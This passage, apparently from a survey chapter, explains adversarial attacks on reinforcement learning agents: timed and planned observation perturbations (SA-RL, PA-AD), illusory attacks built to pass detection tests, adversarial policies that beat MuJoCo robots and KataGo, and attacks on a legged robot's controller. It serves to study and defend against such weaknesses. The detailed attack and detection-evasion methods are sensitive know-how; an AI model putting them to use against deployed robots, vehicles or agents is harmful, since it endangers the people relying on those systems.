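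In A, the agent's Q-values are 10 for action 1, 0 for action 2 and 2 + 5 = 7 for action 3. An attacker who trusts these values forces action 2, which has the lowest, and the agent's return is 0. An attacker who plans works backwards from B, which is worth −20 under attack. This attacker forces action 3 in A and attacks again in B, so the agent's return is 2 − 20 = −18.

The Q-values mislead the first attacker because they are calculated for an agent that follows its normal policy from the next step on, which the agent won't do if the attack continues. The planning attacker instead uses Ṽ, which takes the later attacks into account.

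Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that the common one-step attacks can all miss the worst case. One proof covers attacks that make the agent's best action less likely, as FGSM does. Suppose that this action leads to a state where the agent normally earns 10 but an attack can reduce that to 0, while the alternative gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. The one-step attacker steers the agent towards the alternative, so the agent still earns 5. The strongest attacker makes the best action more likely, because it can then attack in the next state and reduce the reward to 0.

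One-step attacks are still used because they need no training. Venkatesh and colleagues train their agents in a small grid world against a one-step attacker, which picks the observation that leads the agent to the action with the lowest Q-value. For the final tests, they instead use attackers that have learned to plan.

### Attacking only at chosen moments

Lin and colleagues introduced the first attacks that take the course of an episode into account. They reasoned that an attacker who alters every frame is more likely to be noticed, so their strategically timed attack alters only the frames that matter most. Finding the best set of frames exactly is impractical, so they used a simple rule based on how strongly the agent prefers one action to another:

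c(s) = max_a π(a|s) − min_a π(a|s)

For a DQN, a softmax first turns the Q-values into probabilities. If the agent rates two actions at 0.73 and 0.27, for example, c is the difference between them, 0.46. The attacker perturbs the input whenever c reaches a threshold β, so a higher threshold means fewer attacks. In one Pong example, c was high at step 84, and a perturbation changed an upward move into a downward one, which made the agent miss the ball. At step 25, c was low and a perturbation had no effect on the score.

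When the attacker strikes, it pushes the agent towards its least preferred action. Lin and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner method for this, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, a little under two brightness levels per pixel. They tested DQN and A3C agents on five Atari games. On average, attacking about 25% of the time steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them.

The result shows that most perturbations in an every-step attack are unnecessary. But the rule for choosing when to attack relies on the agent's own preferences, so it has the same flaw as the Q-values in the example above. It would skip a moment when the agent rates all actions equally but one leads somewhere the attacker can do great harm. An A3C agent may also be almost certain of an action when the alternatives would barely reduce its reward, and attacking then would achieve little.

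### Luring the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues' second attack, which they call the enchanting attack, has a different aim. The attacker picks a target state and tries to bring the agent there within H steps. A self-driving car could be steered into a particular obstacle this way. The attacker needs a video prediction model, a network that predicts future frames of the game from the current frame and a list of actions. Training this model requires no information about the victim. The attack then repeats four steps:

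1. Sample 2,000 random action sequences and predict where each would lead.
2. Keep the 400 that end closest to the target, sample new sequences that resemble them, and repeat this selection over five rounds.
3. Take the first action of the best sequence and perturb the observation so that the agent chooses that action.
4. Observe what actually happens and plan again from there.

Planning again at every step matters because a perturbation sometimes fails, and the old plan is then useless.

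To avoid hand-picking convenient targets, the researchers saved the game at some point, played H random actions, and used the resulting state as the target. They then restored the saved game and launched the attack. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the prediction model was less accurate.

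These targets were arbitrary, so the experiment shows that an attacker can steer an agent but not how much harm this would do. Success also depended on how closely the final picture resembled the target. In many games, nearly identical pictures can differ in a detail that matters, such as the position of a small enemy.

In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) replaced the target state with a reward that the attacker chooses. This is more flexible because a reward can describe either a target state or an aim that never ends. The paper's example is an attacker who redirects a delivery vehicle to their own property.

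One attack placed a second network in front of a trained DQN. This network receives each observation x and adds a perturbation g(x) of limited ℓ2 size. The researchers trained the two networks as one larger DQN on the attacker's reward but kept the victim's weights fixed, so training had to find perturbations that made the victim's policy serve the attacker's goal. In Pong, that goal was to hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line. The perturbed agents pursued it, although the perturbations were faintly visible.

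The attacker needs the victim's weights to train the second network. During play, the attacker runs that network only once per observation, without computing gradients or planning.

### SA-RL: learning the attack by trial and error

The agents in the three-state and grid examples have so few states that a computer can solve the Bellman equation exactly. This is impossible for a simulated robot, whose joint readings can take endless combinations of values. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* therefore uses the equivalence between attacking and reinforcement learning to train a second agent as the attacker. Sun and colleagues call this method SA-RL.

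The attacker is a neural network that receives the true state s and outputs a change Δ to it. The program clips Δ to the budget ε and passes s + Δ to the victim. The victim acts, the environment responds, and the attacker receives the negative of the victim's reward. PPO then adjusts the attacker's weights as it would for any other agent, while the victim's weights stay fixed.

SA-RL is a black-box attack because the attacker needs only the resulting states and rewards, not the victim's gradients or outputs. But it also needs many practice episodes against the victim and access to the true state. Running a copy of the victim in a simulator provides both, but an attacker who first encounters the victim in the real world has neither.

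The researchers tested SA-RL on PPO agents that control four MuJoCo robots. One of these is Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 readings. Without an attack, the Ant agent's average return was 5,687. An earlier black-box attack cut this to 3,668, and the strongest earlier attack cut it to 268, which left the robot almost motionless. SA-RL cut it to −872 by making the robot run backwards.

Planning accounts for the difference between 268 and −872. A robot that makes a bad movement at every step mostly fails to walk. Running backwards takes a coordinated series of movements, which the attacker has to produce through the victim's own policy. The researchers put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing this attack because a trained network may miss the strongest one. They also trained attackers with several settings and reported the lowest return. That is appropriate for a worst-case test, but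 an attacker from a single training run may do less damage.

### PA-AD: a director and an actor

SA-RL works poorly on images because the attacker has to choose a change for every number in the observation, 28,224 of them for an Atari agent, and learn by trial and error which combinations have any effect. Sun and colleagues' attack, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), splits this task between a "director", which decides what the victim should do, and an "actor", which works out how to perturb the observation so that the victim does it.

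The director is a reinforcement learning agent. If the victim always takes its top-rated action, the director names another action, so in Pong it chooses among six actions instead of setting 28,224 numbers. Its reward is the negative of the victim's, so it learns which wrong actions reduce the victim's later reward. In the example with states A and B, the director would learn to name action 3.

The actor uses the victim's gradients, with no learning of its own, to find a perturbation within the budget that makes the director's chosen action score highest. In the experiments this took a single FGSM step. For robots, the director chooses a target action, such as a set of joint torques, and the actor brings the victim's output as close to it as possible.

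If the victim samples its actions, the director instead chooses a direction in which to shift their probabilities, such as "more up, less down", and the actor pushes as far in that direction as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that at least one of the strongest possible attacks always has this form, so the director doesn't need to choose the size of the push. They also proved that a perfect director and a perfect actor would together find the strongest attack. In practice, the director may not learn the best strategy, and one FGSM step may miss a perturbation that would have worked.

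This division has a price. The actor needs the victim's weights, so PA-AD is a white-box attack, while SA-RL is not.

### Results on undefended agents

Sun and colleagues compared PA-AD with random noise, several one-step attacks and SA-RL, all under the same ℓ∞ budget. The table shows the average returns of undefended agents over 1,000 episodes for each Atari game and 50 for each robot. The one-step column gives the return under the most damaging one-step attack of the two to four they tried on each agent. A2C is a close relative of A3C.

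| Task and agent | ε | No attack | Random noise | Best one-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing, DQN | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Pong, A2C | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | −11 | 20 | −13 |
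| Hopper, PPO | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker, PPO | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant, PPO | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

In the first row, a DQN that won every point in Pong lost every point under PA-AD, with a budget one fifth of the 0.001 that Huang and colleagues used. Random noise of the same size had no effect. But like Huang and colleagues' attack, PA-AD changes each pixel by far less than one brightness step, so it works only inside the victim's software.

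Planning helped the attacker a great deal in RoadRunner and Ant. In Seaquest, however, PA-AD did hardly better than the best one-step attack, and against the A2C agent in Pong the two-point difference was smaller than the spread between episodes. In these last two cases the one-step attack had already removed most of the agent's return, so planning could not reduce it much further.

SA-RL did almost no better than random noise on the Atari games. It had the same number of training steps as PA-AD and might have improved with more, but the result fits the argument that SA-RL has too many numbers to choose when the input is an image. SA-RL beat PA-AD on HalfCheetah, where the input is 17 readings, so PA-AD did not find the strongest attack there.

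In every row, the attack proves only that an agent's return can fall at least that far. A better attacker might push it further, as Sun and colleagues found when they used PA-AD against agents that earlier researchers had trained to resist attacks.

Random noise also cut the Hopper and Walker agents' return by about a third, so some of the damage the attack did to them may reflect poor tolerance of any error in the readings.

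### Attacks that are hard to detect

A perturbation budget limits how much an attacker can change each observation, and Lin and colleagues also limited how many observations the attacker can change. Neither limit guarantees that the sequence of observations looks normal. An agent that moves its paddle up and then observes it further down could detect that something is wrong, even if each observation looks normal by itself.

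Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, limited this kind of evidence directly. They assume that the victim knows what its observations and actions normally look like over an episode, and that it runs the best possible statistical test for an attack. This test compares how likely the whole sequence is with and without an attacker. To pass it, the attacker has to keep the two distributions close:

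minimize the victim's expected return, subject to KL(P_normal ‖ P_attacked) ≤ κ

Here P_normal and P_attacked are the probabilities of each possible sequence without and with the attack. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. The threshold κ is separate from the perturbation budget ε. At κ = 0, the victim's test can do no better than guessing, however large the individual changes are. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack.

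Their simplest example has one step. The environment starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the right action depends on the state. Without an attack, the victim's expected return is 1. An ordinary attacker always shows the wrong state and reduces the return to 0. But the victim now observes state 1 two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, and it can detect this change over many episodes.

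A perfect illusory attacker always lies in state 1 but only half the time in state 2. The victim then observes state 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. It observes the true state in a third of episodes, and its expected return is 1/6, which fits a reward of 2 for the right action in state 1, 0.5 for the right action in state 2, and 0 for a wrong action. Staying undetectable therefore reduces the damage by a sixth. Raising κ lets the attacker do more harm at a greater risk of detection.

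The attacker relies on the environment's randomness to avoid detection. If the task always started the same way and neither the environment nor the agent behaved randomly, every normal episode would follow the same sequence, and any change would stand out.

For larger tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the attacker by reinforcement learning with a penalty for detectability. The penalty grows when the estimated divergence exceeds κ and shrinks when it falls below. Against victims equipped with automatic detectors, the illusory attacks were much more effective than earlier ones, which the detectors caught. A small study suggested that people also find illusory attacks harder to spot, apparently because the altered motion still seems to obey the laws of physics. A victim that cannot detect the attack has no reason to switch to a safe mode or call for help, so the researchers recommend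 protecting sensors and hardware as well as software.

Other attacks restrict perturbations differently. A temporally coupled attack can change its perturbation only slightly from one step to the next, which prevents flicker. Diffusion-guided attacks use an image-generating model to alter what a picture shows while keeping it plausible. These alterations can exceed any small ε, because moving a single object changes some pixels completely. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore exclude diffusion attacks from their tests, so a defence that passes such tests may still fail against a realistic but false picture.

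## Opponents that defeat an agent without altering its inputs

Most people who encounter an agent cannot get between it and its sensors to alter its observations, but they can affect what it observes by acting in its environment. A pedestrian can walk into a self-driving car's view, and a trader can place orders that appear in a rival's market data. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed that ordinary actions like these can make a trained agent fail. They trained opponents, which they called adversarial policies, to defeat one particular victim by acting in the same environment.

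### Training against a fixed victim

Gleave and colleagues model the contest as a two-player Markov game, an MDP in which the next state depends on both players' actions. The victim's policy π stays fixed, so the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, as it does in SA-RL. If the attacker takes action a in state s, the probability of reaching state s′ is

P(s′|s, a) = Σ_b π(b|s) · p(s′|s, a, b)

where the sum covers the victim's possible actions b. The attacker doesn't know π and cannot calculate these probabilities, so it learns from many games against the victim.

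Unlike an SA-RL attacker, which gives the victim false observations, an adversarial policy attacks through its own movements. The victim observes these movements accurately, so a detector that checks for false observations will not detect the attack.

Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

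### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

The researchers attacked agents that an OpenAI team had trained for contests in MuJoCo. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker and reach a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In Sumo Humans and Sumo Ants, each of two robots tries to stay standing longer than the other.

The OpenAI team had trained its agents for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps using self-play, in which agents practise against current and older versions of each other. This seems like good preparation for facing an attacker, because every practice opponent is trying to win. The attackers trained with PPO for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many, and received a reward only at the end of each game. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

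In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It lay on the ground with its limbs contorted and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also stayed on the ground and did not try to block the ball.

In the sumo game, a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the attacker. Against two other victims, the kneeling attacker won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did.

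### Hiding the attacker from the victim

If the attacker wins by influencing what the victim observes, the victim should do better when it can't observe the attacker. Gleave and colleagues tested this by replacing the victim's readings of its opponent's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. The table shows how often the blocker won in You Shall Not Pass.

| Blocker | Runner observes the blocker | Blocker hidden from the runner |
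|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The runner performed worse, as expected, when it could not see a normal blocker, but it won 99% of games when it could not see the adversarial one. The attack therefore worked almost entirely through the runner's observations.

To test whether any strange opponent would confuse the runner, the researchers tried one opponent that moved at random and another that applied no force to its joints. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo contests, so strangeness alone was not enough there. In Kick and Defend, they won 30% to 50% of games as goalkeepers, so part of the adversarial goalkeeper's success may not require an attack.

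The researchers also recorded the victim's activations, the values inside its network, during games. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against one normal opponent, then used it to calculate how probable the activations from games against other opponents were. The adversarial policy caused the least probable activations, but those caused by the random opponent were only slightly more probable. Since the random opponent rarely won outside Kick and Defend, unusual activations cannot fully explain the adversarial policy's wins.

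Adam Gleave gave his best guess at the mechanism to the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2020. A kicker might learn that the direction a goalkeeper faces predicts which way it will dive, and adjust its step accordingly. A goalkeeper in an extreme posture would exaggerate this cue, and the kicker's normally useful reaction could become large enough to throw it off balance. This would be an example of the useful but brittle features that Ilyas and colleagues described in image classifiers.

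### Does the size of the observation matter?

Gleave and colleagues expected a victim to be more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of the numbers it observes. The opponent's joint positions take up 24 of those numbers in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants. As predicted, the attack did much worse in Sumo Ants.

However, the comparison also changes the robot's body. Gleave told Filan that the ants have four legs and a low centre of mass, so they stay upright with little effort, while a humanoid has to keep balancing. In the linear model of adversarial examples, chosen changes have 3.9 times the effect of random ones with 15 inputs and 4.9 times with 24, so the number of inputs makes only a modest difference. The ants' stability may therefore explain more of the result than the size of their observations. Filan proposed testing an ant-shaped attacker against a humanoid victim, which would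 help separate the two explanations.

### Retraining the robots

The obvious fix is to train the victim further against the attacker that beat it. In You Shall Not Pass, this reduced the adversarial blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a runner trained only against the adversarial blocker lost its skill against a normal one. A runner trained against both kept most of that skill, although the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%.

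Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first attacker had, but they did it by lying in the runner's path and tripping it. The retraining had apparently removed the weakness that let a blocker win without contact, which is some progress, since tripping is a more ordinary way to stop an opponent.

Later researchers have extended the method to other settings. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to design the attacker's rewards and focuses on states where a wrong action would hurt the victim most. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attackers that are neither the victim's opponents nor its teammates. It also criticizes earlier attacks in which one member of a cooperating team turns against the rest, because the team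 may have done worse simply from losing a useful member. In its experiments, making one teammate act at random could cause many more failures.

### An attack on a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were skilled only compared with other simulated robots, so limited ability might have explained their weakness. Gleave told Filan that the method would probably also work against a stronger neural network, but would be much harder to use against a victim that looked several moves ahead. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

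In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by occupying the last of them.

KataGo's network, trained through self-play, estimates which moves are promising and how likely each player is to win. The program then uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and evaluates the resulting positions with the network. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move, and 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play better than any human.

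The attacker uses the same kind of search, but it has to predict a different player's replies. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's moves with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues' attacker instead uses its own network on its own turns and KataGo's network on KataGo's turns. This requires what they call grey-box access, meaning the attacker can run the victim's network on any position but cannot read its weights.

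They developed two main versions of this search. The first assumes that KataGo plays straight from its network without searching. The second is exact: it simulates KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. The researchers mostly used the first version, which worked well even though its assumption is wrong when the victim searches.

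The attacker started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full version of KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weaker version. Each time it won often enough, they moved it to a later version, and eventually to versions that searched more. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

### From the pass trick to the cyclic attack

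The first successful attacker led KataGo to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo passed when it had surrounded most of the board, but a few of the attacker's stones remained inside its territory. Under the computer rules KataGo was trained to use, territory containing those stones did not count, so the attacker won. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search.

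Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them, so losing to this attack is weak evidence about KataGo's skill at Go. Wang and colleagues blocked the attack with a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

A new attacker trained against the patched program found a much more serious weakness. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. The attacker then encircles KataGo's ring of surrounding stones from outside and gradually removes its liberties. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring, and typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

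This cyclic attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits, far more search than superhuman play requires. Training it took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on a single graphics processor (GPU), roughly 14% of the compute used to train KataGo but still a large amount for a private individual.

The attacker defeats KataGo, a program that beats professionals, but loses to human amateurs. A program that was better at Go than KataGo would beat those amateurs too.

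### More search, other programs and human players

More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 82% of games against a million visits per move and 72% against ten million. With only 50 games played at each setting, the difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance, but both are clearly below 97.3%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware. Search probably helps so little partly because the network guides it. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine the moves that lead to its capture.

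Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponent. Because the attacker loses to amateurs, even a few wins suggest that these programs share a weakness with KataGo.

Human players provided stronger evidence that the attack transfers to other programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online Go server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. The expert also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other people have since used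 cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. A human attacker needs no access to the victim's network, so an attack developed on an open program can work against a closed one.

### KataGo's retraining and three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting 0.08% of the self-play games in the program's training run from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, a retrained network playing without search beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. After Wang and colleagues trained their attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against the retrained network at 4,096 visits, still using a cyclic attack.

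Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued this contest with three kinds of defence, and trained new attackers against each:

- **More hand-written positions.** KataGo's own training run kept adding cyclic positions, including new ones that Go players had found.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker.
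- **A different kind of network.** KataGo used a convolutional network, whose layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points. The researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board within one layer.

The first two defences worked against the attackers used in training. After nine rounds, for example, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had practised against. New attackers did much better:

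| Defended program | New attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic attack from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | "Atari" cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
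| KataGo after nine rounds | "Atari" cyclic attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

This attacker leaves many of its stones in atari, which means the opponent can capture them on the next move. It used less than 5% of the defended program's training compute. Its win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the program searched more, which shows that the nine rounds did make the program harder to beat with more search. The final-round attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, but it needed 26% of the program's training compute.

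The gift attack is the only attack in the table that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group KataGo had considered dead survives. In a comment on *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer describes this as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why extra search fixes it more easily than the cyclic weakness.

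The vision transformer was a test of Wu's suggestion that convolutional networks might evaluate groups by a local method that fails for large rings. The program played at the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals, but it also lost to cyclic attacks. Even the original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on convolution, although a much larger transformer might avoid it.

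Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. If both players share a blind spot, neither exploits it, so neither learns to correct it. Gleave had raised the same possibility for the robots, and most of the Go programs known to have the weakness learned in broadly the same way. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents but did not test this.

The researchers found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, so a program that trained against enough different attacks might become fully robust. But over their nine rounds of attack and defense, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

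### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

A test against an old attacker can make a defence look better than it is. *ResTNet* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers, and reduced the existing cyclic attacker's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. KataGo's retraining had reduced that attacker's success even further, but a new version of the attacker then succeeded again.

Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* was published in March 2026, but the podcast conversation it adapts may be older. In it, Wu, KataGo's developer, says that thanks to the added examples, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because ring sizes, the groups' liberties and other details combine in too many ways for hand-written examples to cover.

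KataGo's training site announced support for transformers in July 2026 and moved self-play to them from late August. KataGo's strongest rated network is now a transformer. The announcements report greater strength and efficiency but give no results against cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect the new architecture alone to remove the weakness.

### Gaps in training or adversarial examples?

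One could reasonably object that these failures are ordinary gaps in training. A classic adversarial example looks to a person just like an image the network labels correctly, whereas a ring of stones looks different from the groups KataGo usually encounters, and any learner does badly on what it has rarely practised. KataGo's developer supports much of this account in the comment on *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*. Rings are rare in self-play, and the network doesn't generalize well enough from ordinary fights between groups to make up for the lack of practice. The rule behind the gift attack likewise affects almost no other positions.

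Gleave and colleagues, however, count any input designed to make a model err as an adversarial example, so a position can be both an adversarial example and a gap in training. This definition leaves open whether more training data would solve the problem.

The robot experiments suggest that the victims' unfamiliarity with the attacker only partly explains their losses. The random and motionless opponents were also unlike anything in training, yet most victims beat them easily. The attacker had to find particular postures that caused the victim to fall.

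In Go, KataGo's network may have learned a way of counting liberties that fails for rings of stones. In *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 online discussion, KataGo's developer suggested that the network counts a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. A stone that receives a count of three from the east and has one liberty of its own passes four to the west. This works for a line of stones or a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the count can travel all the way around and include the same liberties again. That would make the ring look safer than it is, which fits KataGo's confidence just before it loses.

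As evidence, the developer says in the same discussion that KataGo handles similar problems correctly without a large ring but consistently fails with one. Wang and colleagues found a compatible pattern inside the network, where a few groups of values in one layer differed strongly between a position with a ring and a position in which a single changed stone broke it. Retraining on rings changed the same values. Neither result shows that the network counts in this way, and because the vision transformer also fails, the explanation cannot rely on features unique to convolution.

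The objection is therefore stronger for Go than for the robots, but if rare positions were the whole problem, adding examples should have fixed it. The added examples corrected KataGo's errors in the positions they covered and in many similar ones, but new attackers kept finding rings that KataGo misjudged and that people find no harder than the old ones. Wu notes that a person usually understands the idea after a few examples.

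The contest is also unfair because the attacker can repeatedly play a victim that never learns from its defeats. Gleave told Filan that a chess opponent who could erase Gleave's memory after each game would probably find a way to make him blunder reliably too. A victim that kept learning could remove this advantage, but only if it learned quickly. The robots needed hundreds of millions of timesteps to acquire their skills, and at that rate a victim would lose many games before it adapted.

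## Attacks on robots and vehicles

Outside the simulator, an attacker usually has to attack a robot or car through its physical surroundings, for example by placing an object in front of a camera, changing the light, pushing the robot or interfering with a sensor. Most of the perturbations used on Atari agents would not work this way, because many were too small for a camera to record.

In 2019, Xiao and colleagues listed twelve attacks on reinforcement learning agents and marked only one as physically feasible. That attack changes how the environment behaves, for example by altering a road's surface or a robot's weight distribution, and they tested it only in simulation. Later researchers found other physical attacks, but *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that changing data directly is still easier. As a result, many attacks described as targeting robots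 or cars have never been tested on real ones.

### What a physical attack has to survive

A perturbation for an Atari agent only has to fit one known image. A printed pattern has to work at every distance, angle and brightness at which the camera might record it. The attacker therefore looks for the pattern p that does the most harm on average:

max_p E_{s,ξ} [ J(C(s, p, ξ)) ]

Here C(s, p, ξ) is the image of scene s containing pattern p, seen under viewing conditions ξ, and J measures how far the controller's output is from the correct output. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation.

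Distance matters most for small objects. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera with a 90-degree field of view takes pictures 224 pixels wide. A patch 25 centimetres wide that faces the camera is 28 pixels wide in the picture at one metre, but fewer than 3 at ten metres. On a table in front of a robot arm, the same patch takes up a large part of the picture. To affect a car from further away, the pattern has to be the size of a billboard or a road marking.

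The perturbation budget for a patch is better measured by the area it covers than by the change to each pixel, because a patch can turn a pixel from black to white. A fixed pattern cannot adapt to each new observation, but delay does not affect it. In Korkmaz's Atari experiments, fixed perturbations often did as much harm as ones computed for each new observation.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) notes that path smoothing and mechanical redundancy can partly compensate when an attack disturbs a robot's decisions. *StepTrigger* (2026), a simulation study of a backdoor in a legged robot, lists contact noise, motor delays and calibration errors among the complications that real hardware would add.

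### Making a four-legged robot fall

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked the controller of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The controller had learned to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation, with random noise and pushes to prepare it for the real world. It had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves, and rarely failed in the field.

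The attacker was a second neural network, which the researchers trained with PPO in simulation. It received the same readings as the controller and could interfere in three ways:

- It could add an error of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its own orientation, on each axis.
- It could issue walking commands of up to 0.5 metres per second and turning commands of up to 0.5 radians per second.
- It could apply forces of up to 15 newtons to the feet, about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram object.

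None of these could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in one 0.02-second step. The researchers also penalized large weights in the attacker's network, because attackers trained without this penalty jumped between extremes, which real sensor errors seldom do.

An attacker rewarded with the negative of the victim's reward, as in SA-RL, learned to make the robot walk badly without falling, because most of a walking robot's reward depends on matching the commanded speed and using little torque. To make the robot fall, Shi and colleagues instead penalized the attacker for every step the robot survived and rewarded it for tilting and shaking the robot's body and overloading its joints.

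In simulation, no single kind of interference within these limits could make the robot fall, but any two together could. The researchers then tried false orientation estimates and commands on the real robot as it walked on flat ground. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance, and they stopped the test early to protect the hardware. When they reduced the maximum error to 2°, it kept walking. The simulation matched the real robot's behavior at both error sizes.

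An error of 3° is realistic, since motion-capture measurements showed that the robot's own estimate was sometimes off by almost that much on a flat indoor floor. But the errors have to follow a particular sequence and coincide with unhelpful commands, which probably explains why the controller did so well in the field.

The attacker needed a copy of the controller to practise on, the robot's live readings, and a way to alter the robot's orientation estimate and commands, but not the controller's weights. The attack was therefore digital. It shows that a weakness found in simulation also exists in the real robot, but not that a bystander could exploit it.

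The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) suggests that an attacker could time the interference for when a walking robot is least stable, much as Lin and colleagues timed their attacks on Atari agents. Shi and colleagues did not test timing separately, so how much it would help an attacker is unknown.

### Can people or ordinary tests find the same weakness?

Engineers usually test a walking robot by pushing it. Shi and colleagues compared this with their own method, a learned attacker, on a simpler simulated controller that was also trained by reinforcement learning. Four standard tests used random or constant pushes of up to 100 newtons, and none made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. The learned attacker, with the same maximum force, made it fall every time.

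The researchers also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack this controller with joysticks for five minutes each. Three made the robot fall, with average times ranging from 4.0 to 11.5 seconds. A learned attacker averaged 1.38 seconds, even though it could not observe the joints and could change its actions only five times a second. Five minutes is a short time, so the volunteers' results are weak evidence of what a determined person could do. The comparison with the standard tests is more worrying, because a developer whose controller passed all four could conclude that the robot was safe.

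The researchers also made a simulated Unitree A1 robot fall when it was using a model predictive controller, which calculates movements from equations of motion instead of learning them. The fragility is therefore not due only to neural networks. Some of it may come from the difficulty of balancing with false information about which way is up.

### Retraining the robot on its failures

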